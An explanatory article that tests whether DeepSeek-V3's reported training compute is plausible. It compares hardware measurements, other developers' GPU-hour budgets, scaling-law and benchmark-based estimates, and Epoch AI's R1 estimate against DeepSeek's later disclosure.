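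DeepSeek's speed was thus unusually good for its time. It beat Nvidia's later result even though its chips had slower links. This is plausible, because DeepSeek's engineers designed the model and the software together for one cluster, whereas Nvidia's library has to work for many models. Yan and colleagues also say their settings may not be the best possible. But the H100 test can show only what the hardware can do, not whether DeepSeek already had good enough software in 2024.

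### The code and traces DeepSeek published

DeepSeek answered part of that question itself. In late February 2025, about two months after V3's release, it published several pieces of its training software:

- DeepEP moves tokens between chips to the experts that handle them and returns the results.
- DeepGEMM multiplies grids of 8-bit numbers with the block-by-block scaling that V3 used.
- DualPipe schedules the stages of the model so that the chips calculate during data transfers.

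Anyone with suitable GPUs can time these programs. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepEP moved more than 40 gigabytes per second per GPU in tests on 16 to 128 GPUs, close to the limit of the network adapters. Outsiders can repeat that test without trusting DeepSeek or having a cluster of 2,048 GPUs, and they can time DeepGEMM on a single GPU.

Other engineers soon used DeepEP. The PyTorch and Nebius team found that it raised their training speed on B200s by 32 percent, from 651 to 859 tokens per second. Yan and colleagues used it in their H100 test, so Nvidia's 1,412 tokens per second depends on DeepSeek's own code and is not a fully independent reproduction. That dependence does help in judging what DeepSeek could do in 2024, because the part of the software that handles V3's worst bottleneck existed within weeks of the model's release and works on other people's machines.

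DeepSeek also published performance traces, which record each calculation and data transfer on a chip. A reader can open them in a web browser and see these operations as bars on a timeline. The training trace covers one forward and one backward pass through four of V3's expert layers, with the experts spread over 64 chips and sequences of 4,096 tokens, as in pretraining. Outsiders can use it to check whether the transfers overlap with the arithmetic and how long each operation takes, then compare those times with what DeepGEMM and DeepEP achieve on their own chips.

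The traces have the same limits as Nvidia's tests and some additional ones. DeepSeek made them with artificially balanced experts and left out the traffic between successive stages of the model. They cover a fraction of a second and don't show when DeepSeek's cluster trained V3 or for how long. DeepSeek did not release its complete training program or the training text, so outsiders can test the components but can't repeat the full training run.

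The code and Nvidia's measurements make it hard to argue that 2,048 H800s were too slow for the reported training run. But speed tests can't show how much text DeepSeek used or how often it had to restart training.

### Other developers' training budgets

Another way to judge V3's GPU-hours is to compare them with those of similar models from other developers, though few developers publish enough to do this. The active parameters and token counts below come from the developers, and the FLOP are calculated with the simple six-operation rule.

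| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | FLOP (calculated) | GPU-hours | Source of GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million (H800) | Official |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 2.38 million (H100) | Official |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | about 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5.0 million (H100) | Official |
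| gpt-oss-120b | 5.1 billion | Not published | Unknown | 2.1 million (H100) | Official |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | about 2.6 million (H800) | Estimate |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 billion | 36 trillion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | about 4.7 million (H100) | Estimate |

Meta's two Llama 4 models, released in April 2025, make the best comparison because Meta published both their token counts and their GPU-hours. Dividing each model's training FLOP by its GPU-hours gives 262 trillion FLOP per second per chip for Maverick and 227 trillion for Scout. The same calculation gives 343 trillion for V3, so DeepSeek's chips would have run 31 percent faster than Maverick's and 51 percent faster than Scout's.

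Less efficient runs at Meta are a more likely explanation for this gap than understated hours at DeepSeek, because Nvidia's H100 test reached a similar speed to DeepSeek's using V3's own architecture. Even if DeepSeek had done no better than Meta, V3's pretraining would have taken 3.5 to 4.0 million GPU-hours, or $7 million to $8 million at $2 an hour.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an openly released model from August 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours to train, according to its model card. That is four-fifths of V3's pretraining total, so a leading American company has also reported training a model with a similar amount of GPU time. The figure is harder to check than DeepSeek's because OpenAI says only that the model trained on trillions of tokens and doesn't divide the hours between pretraining and later stages. Nvidia measured about 6,000 tokens per second per GPU for this model on H100s. At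 that speed, 2.1 million hours would cover about 45 trillion tokens, but OpenAI's software may have been faster or slower.

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K2 in July 2025 with an architecture closely modeled on V3's. Moonshot also trained on H800s but did not publish its GPU-hours. The table's estimate of about 2.6 million H800-hours for K2's pretraining is based on Nvidia's tests, in which K2 processed tokens 8 percent faster than V3 on the same GB300 chips. It assumes that Moonshot's software was as good as DeepSeek's. Because the estimate also assumes DeepSeek's training speed, it can't be used as evidence for that speed. Moonshot did, however, choose nearly the same amount of computation as DeepSeek for a similar model.

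The estimate for Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, assumes a training speed of 2,132 tokens per second per GPU, which Yan and colleagues measured on 256 H100s. The model has fewer active parameters than DeepSeek-V3, but Alibaba trained it on more than twice as much text, so the total FLOP is about 45 percent higher.

Patel and Nishball also put a DeepSeek training run at only $5 million, in an aside about Llama's costs. Patel criticized the "$6M" headline in January 2025, but he evidently did not dispute the cost of the final run.

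All the official GPU-hours in the table are self-reported, and no outside auditor has confirmed them. Meta and OpenAI published theirs after DeepSeek had made low training costs a selling point, which gave them a reason to keep their counts low. Their figures make V3's budget look ordinary for an open mixture-of-experts model of 2025, but they don't show how many hours DeepSeek's chips ran.

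## Comparing V3's benchmark scores with its compute

Some people doubted DeepSeek's figure because V3 matched or beat models that had used far more training compute.

The doubters' argument relies on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably with its training compute. Amodei, who helped document these laws at OpenAI, illustrates them with made-up numbers. A model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. Inferring a model's cost from its score this way requires every developer to be on the same curve, but a developer with better methods gets the same score for less. Amodei says AI companies regularly find improvements that cut the cost of a given score by a factor of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and once in a while 10. The doubters' argument therefore works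 only if DeepSeek could not have been much more efficient than the developers of the models it matched.

In the post that Willison quoted, Karpathy compared V3's small cluster with the expected 16,000 GPUs and with the clusters of around 100,000 that companies were then building. But cluster size mostly affects how long a run takes. On 16,000 chips at the same speed, V3's pretraining would have taken a week instead of 55 days, and Llama 3.1 405B's training would have taken 80 days. Karpathy also noted the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours between the two models, which is a better measure of the difference in compute.

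### V3's base model against Llama and Qwen

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares V3's base model with the base models of Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2.5 72B, two large open models. Meta released Llama in July 2024 and trained it with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba released Qwen that September and trained it with about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The simple six-operation rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, so Llama used nearly twelve times as much compute as V3, and Qwen used 2.4 times as much. Neither Llama nor Qwen is a mixture-of-experts model.

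Base models suit this comparison because their scores leave out post-training, in which DeepSeek also taught V3's chat version with text from an R1 model. DeepSeek tested every model with the same software and settings, and it counts scores within 0.3 points of each other as equal. These are some of the results:

| Test | Subject | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
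| MATH | Competition mathematics | 54.4 | 49.0 | 61.6 |
| GSM8K | School word problems | 88.3 | 83.5 | 89.3 |
| HumanEval | Writing short programs | 53.0 | 54.9 | 65.2 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicting a program's output | 59.9 | 59.9 | 69.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | Hard exam questions | 58.3 | 52.8 | 64.4 |
| C-Eval | Chinese exam questions | 89.2 | 72.5 | 90.1 |
| TriviaQA | Factual recall | 71.9 | 82.7 | 82.9 |
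| NaturalQuestions | Factual recall | 33.2 | 41.5 | 40.0 |
| RACE-High | Reading comprehension | 50.3 | 56.8 | 51.3 |
| Pile-test | Text prediction, in bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.638 | 0.542 | 0.548 |

DeepSeek's full table has 31 tests scored in points, plus the text-prediction test. V3 beat Llama on 20 of the 31, tied on six and lost on five. Some of its largest leads came on Chinese exams, which probably reflects how much Chinese text each company used in training. V3 also led by 12.6 points on MATH, a mathematics test, and by 10.3 on HumanEval, a coding test.

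A company can raise a model's scores in mathematics and code without using more compute, by including more of both in the training text. That can't explain why V3 matched Llama on factual recall and text prediction, even though Llama was trained with nearly twelve times as much compute. Of these tests, text prediction is the closest to what pretraining optimizes. It measures how many bits a computer would need, on average, to store each byte of text using the model's predictions, and the figure for V3 was only 1 percent higher than for Llama.

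V3's architecture probably accounts for part of this. A mixture-of-experts model can store a great deal in experts it rarely uses, and V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, compared with Llama's 405 billion. The earlier DeepSeek-V2 fits the same explanation. It uses 21 billion parameters per token, less than a third of Qwen's 72 billion, but has 236 billion in total. It recalled more facts than Qwen (80.0 on TriviaQA) and predicted text better (0.606 bits per byte), although Qwen beat it by 11 points on MATH.

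Alibaba's Qwen beat Llama by 5.4 points on MATH and 5.5 on MMLU-Pro with about a fifth of Llama's compute. Anyone who infers from V3's benchmark scores that DeepSeek hid most of its compute would have to suspect Alibaba of the same thing.

DeepSeek chose these tests and ran them itself. The three companies have published their models' weights, so outsiders can repeat the measurements. But outsiders can't check whether V3's training text contained questions from the tests, because DeepSeek hasn't released that text.

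### Architecture, data and time

Epoch AI answered the doubters by pointing to algorithmic progress. Llama 3 70B, which scored lower than V3 despite using more compute, lacked many of V3's main architectural improvements. One was V3's form of attention, which keeps a compressed record of earlier tokens. DeepSeek had tested it in ablation experiments for V2 and reported better scores than with two common alternatives. Epoch AI was unsure how far to trust those experiments. It knew less about DeepSeek's training text but thought the text had probably improved too.

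V3's technical report includes ablation experiments on two other changes. DeepSeek trained pairs of models with about 229 billion parameters on the same text, one with the change and one without it:

- Training the model to predict an additional token ahead raised its HumanEval score from 44.5 to 53.7 and its GSM8K score from 72.3 to 74.0, while MMLU, a broad exam test, slipped from 67.5 to 66.6.
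- A new way of keeping the experts equally busy raised HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3 and GSM8K from 70.7 to 74.5.

Text prediction improved by only 0.001 and 0.004 bits per byte in the two experiments. Changes in training method can therefore raise code and mathematics scores substantially while leaving text prediction almost unchanged. V3 differs from Llama in a similar way, though neither of the changes tested could produce an elevenfold saving by itself. DeepSeek reports only one pair of models of this size for each change. HumanEval also has only 164 problems, so the gain of 9.2 points amounts to 15 more problems solved.

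Many people were impressed that V3 beat OpenAI's GPT-4o. Patel and colleagues objected to the comparison because GPT-4o came out in May 2024, seven months before V3. They cited estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls fourfold a year, and said nobody should be shocked if costs fell another fivefold by the end of 2025. They also said Amodei had argued for a tenfold improvement, though he guessed about fourfold in his essay of the same month.

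Amodei compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote the essay. If training costs fall by a factor of four each year, a model as good as Sonnet should have become three to four times cheaper to train in that time. He judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet by an amount equivalent to about a factor of two in compute. Together, these factors would make V3 about eight times cheaper to train than Sonnet, a saving he called "totally normal".

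Amodei said only that Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If it cost $45 million, V3's $5.576 million is about eight times less, which matches his trend. If it cost $30 million, V3 was only 5.4 times cheaper, so it cost more than the trend would predict. Amodei leaned toward V3 being costlier than the trend, calling DeepSeek "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

His factor of two is a competitor's judgment, and he admitted that the scaling curve is a crude average over different strengths. Without that factor, if Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 would be 1.3 to 1.8 times cheaper than the trend, a much smaller discrepancy than the doubters saw.

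### How fast the compute requirement falls

All these replies depend on a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody can observe directly. New models usually have both better methods and more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) separates their effects in three steps.

They first put models on a common scale of ability, because few models have taken the same tests. Each model *m* has an ability *C*, and each benchmark *b* has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*:

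score(*m*, *b*) = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The second step relates ability to training compute, *F*:

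*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

In this formula, *k* is the gain in ability from more compute, and *b* now stands for the quality of the algorithms and data. Models of different sizes trained with the same methods have the same *b*, so any difference in their ability should come from compute. Ho and colleagues had enough data to estimate *k* for three generations of Meta's Llama models, and got an average of 0.168.

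Once they knew *k*, they could calculate *b* for every model whose compute was available. Among the most capable models of their time, excluding distilled ones, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given ability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6.

That result is very sensitive to *k*. The first two Llama generations give rates of fivefold and fourfold a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. Ho and colleagues distrusted the Llama 3.1 result but found no good reason to drop it. Their full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. When they tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

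Other estimates are mostly lower:

- Amodei's team put the rate at 1.68-fold a year in 2020.
- *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses about threefold, from a 2024 study also led by Ho. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would need only about 1,000 two years later.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

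The rate may be much higher for a company catching up with abilities others have already reached, as DeepSeek was. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests sixtyfold a year. One commenter read some of the post's data as showing a 16- to 26-fold yearly fall in cost and thought even that was an overestimate, but also thought threefold was too low. The commenter noted that estimates from pretraining alone leave out distillation and post-training, which help later developers catch up.

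Efficiency may also not improve at a steady yearly rate. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 percent of the efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move to the transformer, the attention-based design that nearly all language models now use. The other was a better balance between a model's size and its amount of training text. Both changes save more compute at larger scales, so the measured rate depends on how much compute a model uses and which older model it is compared with.

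Llama 3.1 405B and V3 both came after these changes, so an average that includes the changes is a poor guide to how much two companies' training methods could differ in late 2024. DeepSeek used a mixture of experts and Meta did not, and that difference has little to do with the five months between their releases.

### Predicting V3's compute from older models

A naive capability test nevertheless uses such an average. It takes a model of similar ability, discounts its compute for the time that has passed, and compares the result with the claim. Llama 3.1 405B came out five months before V3, so at a yearly rate of *r* the prediction is:

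3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ *r*^(5/12)

| Yearly fall in compute needed (*r*) | Predicted compute for V3 (FLOP) | Multiple of 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 |
| 3-fold | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 7.3 |
| 4-fold | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 |
| 6-fold | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 |
| 9-fold | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 |
| 50-fold | 7.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 |

If the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls threefold to sixfold a year, V3 should have needed five to seven times as much compute as DeepSeek's figures imply. Even at the top of Ho and colleagues' range, the expected compute is more than twice the implied amount. The requirement would have to fall about 360-fold a year to match DeepSeek's figures.

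V3's active parameters are known from its weights, so any extra compute in pretraining has to come from extra text. To use 1.8 to 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, V3 would have needed 81 to 108 trillion tokens instead of 14.8 trillion. That is at least twice as many as Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout the following year. At the training speed given in DeepSeek's hardware paper, 2,048 H800s would have taken 10 to 13 months to train V3 on that much text, so training would have begun before DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024. DeepSeek could have finished sooner with more chips, but it would still have had to find and hide an enormous amount of text. This weakens the benchmark evidence against DeepSeek, which is strong at face value.

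The prediction changes a great deal with a different reference model. Qwen2.5 72B came out three months before V3, and Llama 3 70B eight months before. Amodei puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7 to 10 months before V3. Anthropic has not published the model's compute, but $30 million at $2 per H100-hour and 40 percent utilization would buy about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table uses rates of threefold to sixfold a year:

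| Reference model | Its compute (FLOP) | Months before V3 | Predicted compute for V3 (FLOP) | Multiple of 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 5 | 1.8–2.4 × 10²⁵ | 5.5–7.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ (rough guess) | 7–10 | 4.8–11 × 10²⁴ | 1.5–3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 5.0–5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5–1.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 | 1.9–3.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.6–0.9 |

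Raising the yearly rate from threefold to sixfold lowers the prediction based on Llama 3.1 405B by only a quarter, while replacing that model with Qwen lowers it by about three quarters. The highest prediction in the table is more than twelve times the lowest.

Some of the four models match V3 better than others. V3 scored far above Llama 3 70B, so the prediction in the last row is only a lower bound. V3 also scored higher than Qwen, so the prediction from Qwen is somewhat low. The prediction from Sonnet is too high if Amodei was right that V3 was the weaker model. Applying his factor of two lowers it to between 0.7 and 1.7 times V3's figure.

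Only the comparison with Llama 3.1 405B makes DeepSeek's claim look implausible, and Qwen's results suggest that Llama was inefficient for its time. The prediction based on Qwen is harder to dismiss. It corresponds to training on 22 to 27 trillion tokens, which DeepSeek could have collected, since Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion a few months later. But the predicted compute is less than twice what DeepSeek reported, and V3's architecture could easily explain the difference.

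Gaps as large as the one between Llama and V3 also occur between models whose developers nobody accuses of hiding compute. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a contribution to an online debate about algorithmic progress, compares three older model families on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Gopher, from 2021, reached the same score as Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, both from 2023, with roughly a tenth of the compute. None of the three used distillation, and Gopher's paper describes no method that obviously explains its advantage. Assuming that newer models need less compute would have made the prediction worse here.

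### Estimating compute from many benchmarks

Epoch AI uses a more careful version of the same inference when a company doesn't publish a model's size or training data. Epoch AI's guide to its database describes the procedure:

1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models whose training compute is known.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
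4. Hold back some of the scores and check that the estimates stay reasonable without them.
5. Combine the result with anything known about the company's chips.

In January 2025, Epoch AI used benchmark scores to estimate the missing compute figures for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of the best-known American models that people compared with V3 had no published compute, so the comparison relied on these estimates.

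The main source of error is efficiency, because a curve fitted to older models gives the compute those models would have needed and so overestimates the compute of a more efficient one. To limit this error for leading 2024 models, Epoch AI fitted its curves only to models at least about as efficient as Llama 3. It also advises against using the estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

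Estimating V3's compute from such curves can easily go wrong. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain's analysis for Epoch AI, found that ten times more compute added about 17 points on the hardest MATH problems. If the same slope held for the whole test, V3's 12.6-point lead over Llama would correspond to 5.5 times Llama's compute, or about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than 60 times what DeepSeek's figures imply. V3's tie with Llama on TriviaQA would correspond to Llama's own compute, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the choice of test alone changes the estimate more than fivefold. Denain warned that the MATH trend was noisy and that newer models, including R1, did better than older ones. The trend was less noisy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, at about 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

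Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the error from any single test, but it doesn't help if the model is more efficient than the reference models on all of them.

Epoch AI's database labels its figures "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90 percent intervals that extend by a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction. If an analyst concluded from V3's scores that it had used as much compute as Llama, a tenfold margin would put the low end of the interval at 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above V3's 3.3 × 10²⁴. The widest margin would easily include V3's figure. Epoch AI counts a figure as confident when the developer has reported all the details. The label describes how much guesswork went into a number, not whether the developer reported honestly.

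### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Outsiders can rarely check how accurate such estimates are, because leading companies keep their training compute secret. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, provided a partial check on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He wrote that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models had typically been too high, and that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to algorithmic progress, but still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

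In a LessWrong discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov recalled guessing that Anthropic had trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on about 50,000 H100s. Nesov halved the number of chips almost immediately after the disclosure. The guess was based on chip supplies and profit margins, so evidence other than benchmark scores can also lead to an overestimate. Nesov also pointed out that the word "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

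Anthropic's statement, like DeepSeek's, is self-reported, and it makes the company's engineers look good. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company believed it trained more efficiently than its peers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. But he also said Anthropic wanted regulators to lower their compute threshold for large developers' models from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, which might affect Anthropic more than most companies. V3 would fall below even the lower threshold.

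The statement is about models released more than a year after V3, so it can't confirm DeepSeek's figure. But it shows that outsiders can overestimate the compute used to train a strong model. If DeepSeek was unusually efficient, the doubters would have made the same mistake.

Kaplan's data also show that post-training can make benchmark scores a misleading guide to compute. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, at 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic did not test all the models in the same way, so small differences may mean little. Comparing V3's base model with Llama's avoids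 most of the distortion from post-training, but the problem remains in comparisons of R1 with other companies' finished models, because R1 owes its gains over V3 to reinforcement learning on the same base model.

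## R1's reinforcement learning: the estimate and the disclosure

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 without saying how much compute its reinforcement learning had used. Outsiders estimated it from the few details in the preprint, and in September DeepSeek published its own figures. R1 is therefore a rare case in which anyone can compare, term by term, an outside estimate of training compute with the developer's later figures.

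### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the January preprint, published in *Nature*, describes the procedure. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. A program then checked each answer, either by comparing a mathematical result with the known solution or by running code against test cases. The model received a reward for correct answers and another for keeping its working separate from the final result.

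The training method, group relative policy optimization, compares each answer with the others to the same question. If answer *i* earned the reward *r*, its advantage *A* is:

*A* = (*r* − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more likely and those of the wrong answers less likely. It also caps how much a single update can change these probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek updated every 400 steps.

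An older method, proximal policy optimization, needs a second model to predict rewards, usually about as large as the one being trained. Comparing answers within a group avoids the computation that second model requires.

If all 16 answers are wrong, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so the base model has to succeed at least occasionally. V3's base model started at 15.6 percent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). With that success rate on every question, a group of 16 would include at least one right answer 93 percent of the time. With a success rate of 1 percent, that would fall to 15 percent. According to the *Nature* paper's supplement, DeepSeek's early trials on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful progress on AIME, while larger models did improve. As their answers grew longer, the smaller models tended to repeat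 themselves and couldn't make good use of the extra reasoning.

R1-Zero reasoned well, but its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore used it as a source of examples and made R1 in four further stages:

1. R1-Zero answered thousands of questions. DeepSeek kept the correct, readable answers, used V3 and human annotators to improve the style, and fine-tuned V3's base model on them.
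2. The resulting model went through a first stage of reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. DeepSeek used that model to write about 600,000 correct reasoning samples and added about 200,000 samples on subjects such as writing and translation. It then went back to V3's base model and fine-tuned it on the whole collection.
4. A second stage of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps, trained the model to be helpful and harmless as well as to reason.

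Guo and colleagues tested the model after each stage. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, measures how often another model prefers its replies to general requests:

| Model | Latest training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9 | 75.8 | 24.7 |
| After stage 1 | Fine-tuning on starter examples | 59.0 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| After stage 2 | First reinforcement learning stage | 74.0 | 70.7 | 55.8 |
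| After stage 3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 71.2 | 62.1 |
| R1 | Second reinforcement learning stage | 79.8 | 71.5 | 87.6 |

Most of R1's mathematical ability was thus already present in R1-Zero. The later stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In January 2025, Epoch AI estimated the cost of R1-Zero's training by working out how much text the model had written. It needed four numbers:

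- **Steps:** about 8,000, from graphs in the preprint.
- **Questions per step:** 1,024, a number from earlier DeepSeek research, because the preprint gave none.
- **Answers per question:** 64, also from the earlier research.
- **Tokens per answer:** about 4,000 on average, from another graph.

Multiplying these figures gives 2.1 trillion tokens. Generating each token takes 2 FLOP per active parameter, as in any forward pass. V3's form of attention adds about 2 more when the text is around 4,000 tokens long, and the backward pass adds another 4. Using this total of 8 FLOP for each of V3's 37 billion active parameters, Epoch AI estimated that the training took 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, a little under a fifth of V3's pretraining compute.

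To convert this into a dollar cost, Epoch AI assumed that the chips ran as efficiently as in pretraining. That gives about 490,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $1 million.

Two rough checks supported the result. Generating 8,000 answers of 4,000 tokens each, one after another, at the 50 tokens per second that DeepSeek's public service delivered would take seven to eight days, which seemed a reasonable length for the run. At DeepSeek's price of $1.10 per million tokens of V3 output, 2 trillion tokens would cost $2.2 million, or $600,000 at the discounted price available at the time.

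Epoch AI's largest uncertainty was the batch size, the number of questions and answers in each step. It thought 512 questions per step was quite plausible, and that would halve the cost. But the later reinforcement learning might double it. Epoch AI therefore kept its estimate of $1 million for all of R1's training after V3, and thought it about equally likely to be too high or too low.

Patel and colleagues wrote at the end of January that DeepSeek had left out R1's compute because the figure would reveal that the company had more GPUs than it had publicly suggested. They argued that reinforcement learning on this scale takes a lot of computing, especially to generate the training samples, but they did not estimate how much R1 had taken.

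### What DeepSeek disclosed

DeepSeek published the cost in the *Nature* supplement, again at an assumed $2 per H800-hour:

| Work | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning samples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero took about 198 hours on 512 H800s, and R1 took roughly 80 hours on the same chips. That comes to 101,376 and 40,960 GPU-hours, as in the table. The supplement also gives R1's training time as "about 4 days", or 96 hours, which would raise the total to about $310,000.

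V3's base model, including the extension of its context, took 2.783 million GPU-hours. Producing R1 from scratch therefore took 2.93 million, or about $5.86 million at the same price per GPU-hour. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, and R1 needed about 29 times as many beyond the base model.

Press reports introduced new errors. HyperAI Super Neural's *DeepSeek‑R1 Costs $294K to Train* gave the number of chips as 648, evidently by dropping the asterisk from DeepSeek's "64*8", which meant 64 servers with eight GPUs each. With 648 chips, R1-Zero would have taken 128,000 GPU-hours, not 101,000.

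CTV News, which carried a Reuters report, correctly gave 512 chips but paired the $294,000 with R1's 80 hours alone. Those hours account for only $82,000, because R1-Zero's 198 hours make up most of the cost. The report also compared the $294,000 with a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training "foundational" models had cost much more than $100 million. But the $294,000 was the cost of improving an existing model, not building one. Scientific American explained that this was on top of about $6 million for the base model, but stated in its subheading that DeepSeek made the model for $300,000. Some September reports left out V3's cost, which many reports in January had given as R1's.

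The disclosure is hard to reconcile with the view that DeepSeek had been hiding a huge training run. R1's training used a quarter as many chips as V3's, and V3's 2,048 chips could have supplied all its GPU-hours in three days. Even if DeepSeek had secretly used all 2,048 chips for the reported number of hours, R1 would have cost about $1.15 million, a fifth of V3's reported total.

Patel and colleagues had stressed the computing needed to create training samples, a cost that can be checked against the length of the samples. The reasoning samples total about 4.1 billion tokens, according to the supplement. Generating them would cost about $4,500 at the $1.10 per million tokens that DeepSeek charged for V3's output. The table lists $10,000, enough to generate more than twice as much text and discard the excess. DeepSeek generated several answers to each question and kept only correct ones,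 but it hasn't published how many it discarded.

The table covers only the runs that led to the released model. DeepSeek first tested the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100 chips, according to the supplement, which gives no hours for that work. Patel and colleagues could still be right that R1's development as a whole took far more computing than the final runs. Peer reviewers don't normally audit a company's machine records, so the published hours remain DeepSeek's own claim.

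### Why the estimate came close

Guo and colleagues also published the numbers that Epoch AI had to guess. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 answers to each, or 512 answers per step. Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. DeepSeek used the same batch size when it applied the method to a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba.

The average answer length is still uncertain, because the authors show it only in a graph. They do give its limits: 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and 65,536 after that. Answers became markedly longer when the limit doubled. Epoch AI's average of 4,000 covered only the first 8,000 steps, so it is probably too low for the full run. Using it anyway shows the effect of the other terms:

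| Term | Epoch AI, January 2025 | With DeepSeek's later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 8,000 | 10,400 |
| Answers per step | 65,536 | 512 |
| Tokens per answer | 4,000 | 4,000 (assumed) |
| Tokens written | 2.1 trillion | 21 billion |
| FLOP | 6.1 × 10²³ | 6.3 × 10²¹ |
| Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 343 | 17 |
| GPU-hours | about 490,000 | 101,000 |

Epoch AI had overestimated the amount of computation by a factor of 97 and the speed of the chips by a factor of 20. These errors largely cancelled, so its estimate for R1-Zero was about five times too high. Its estimate for everything after V3 was $1 million, 3.4 times the $294,000 DeepSeek reported.

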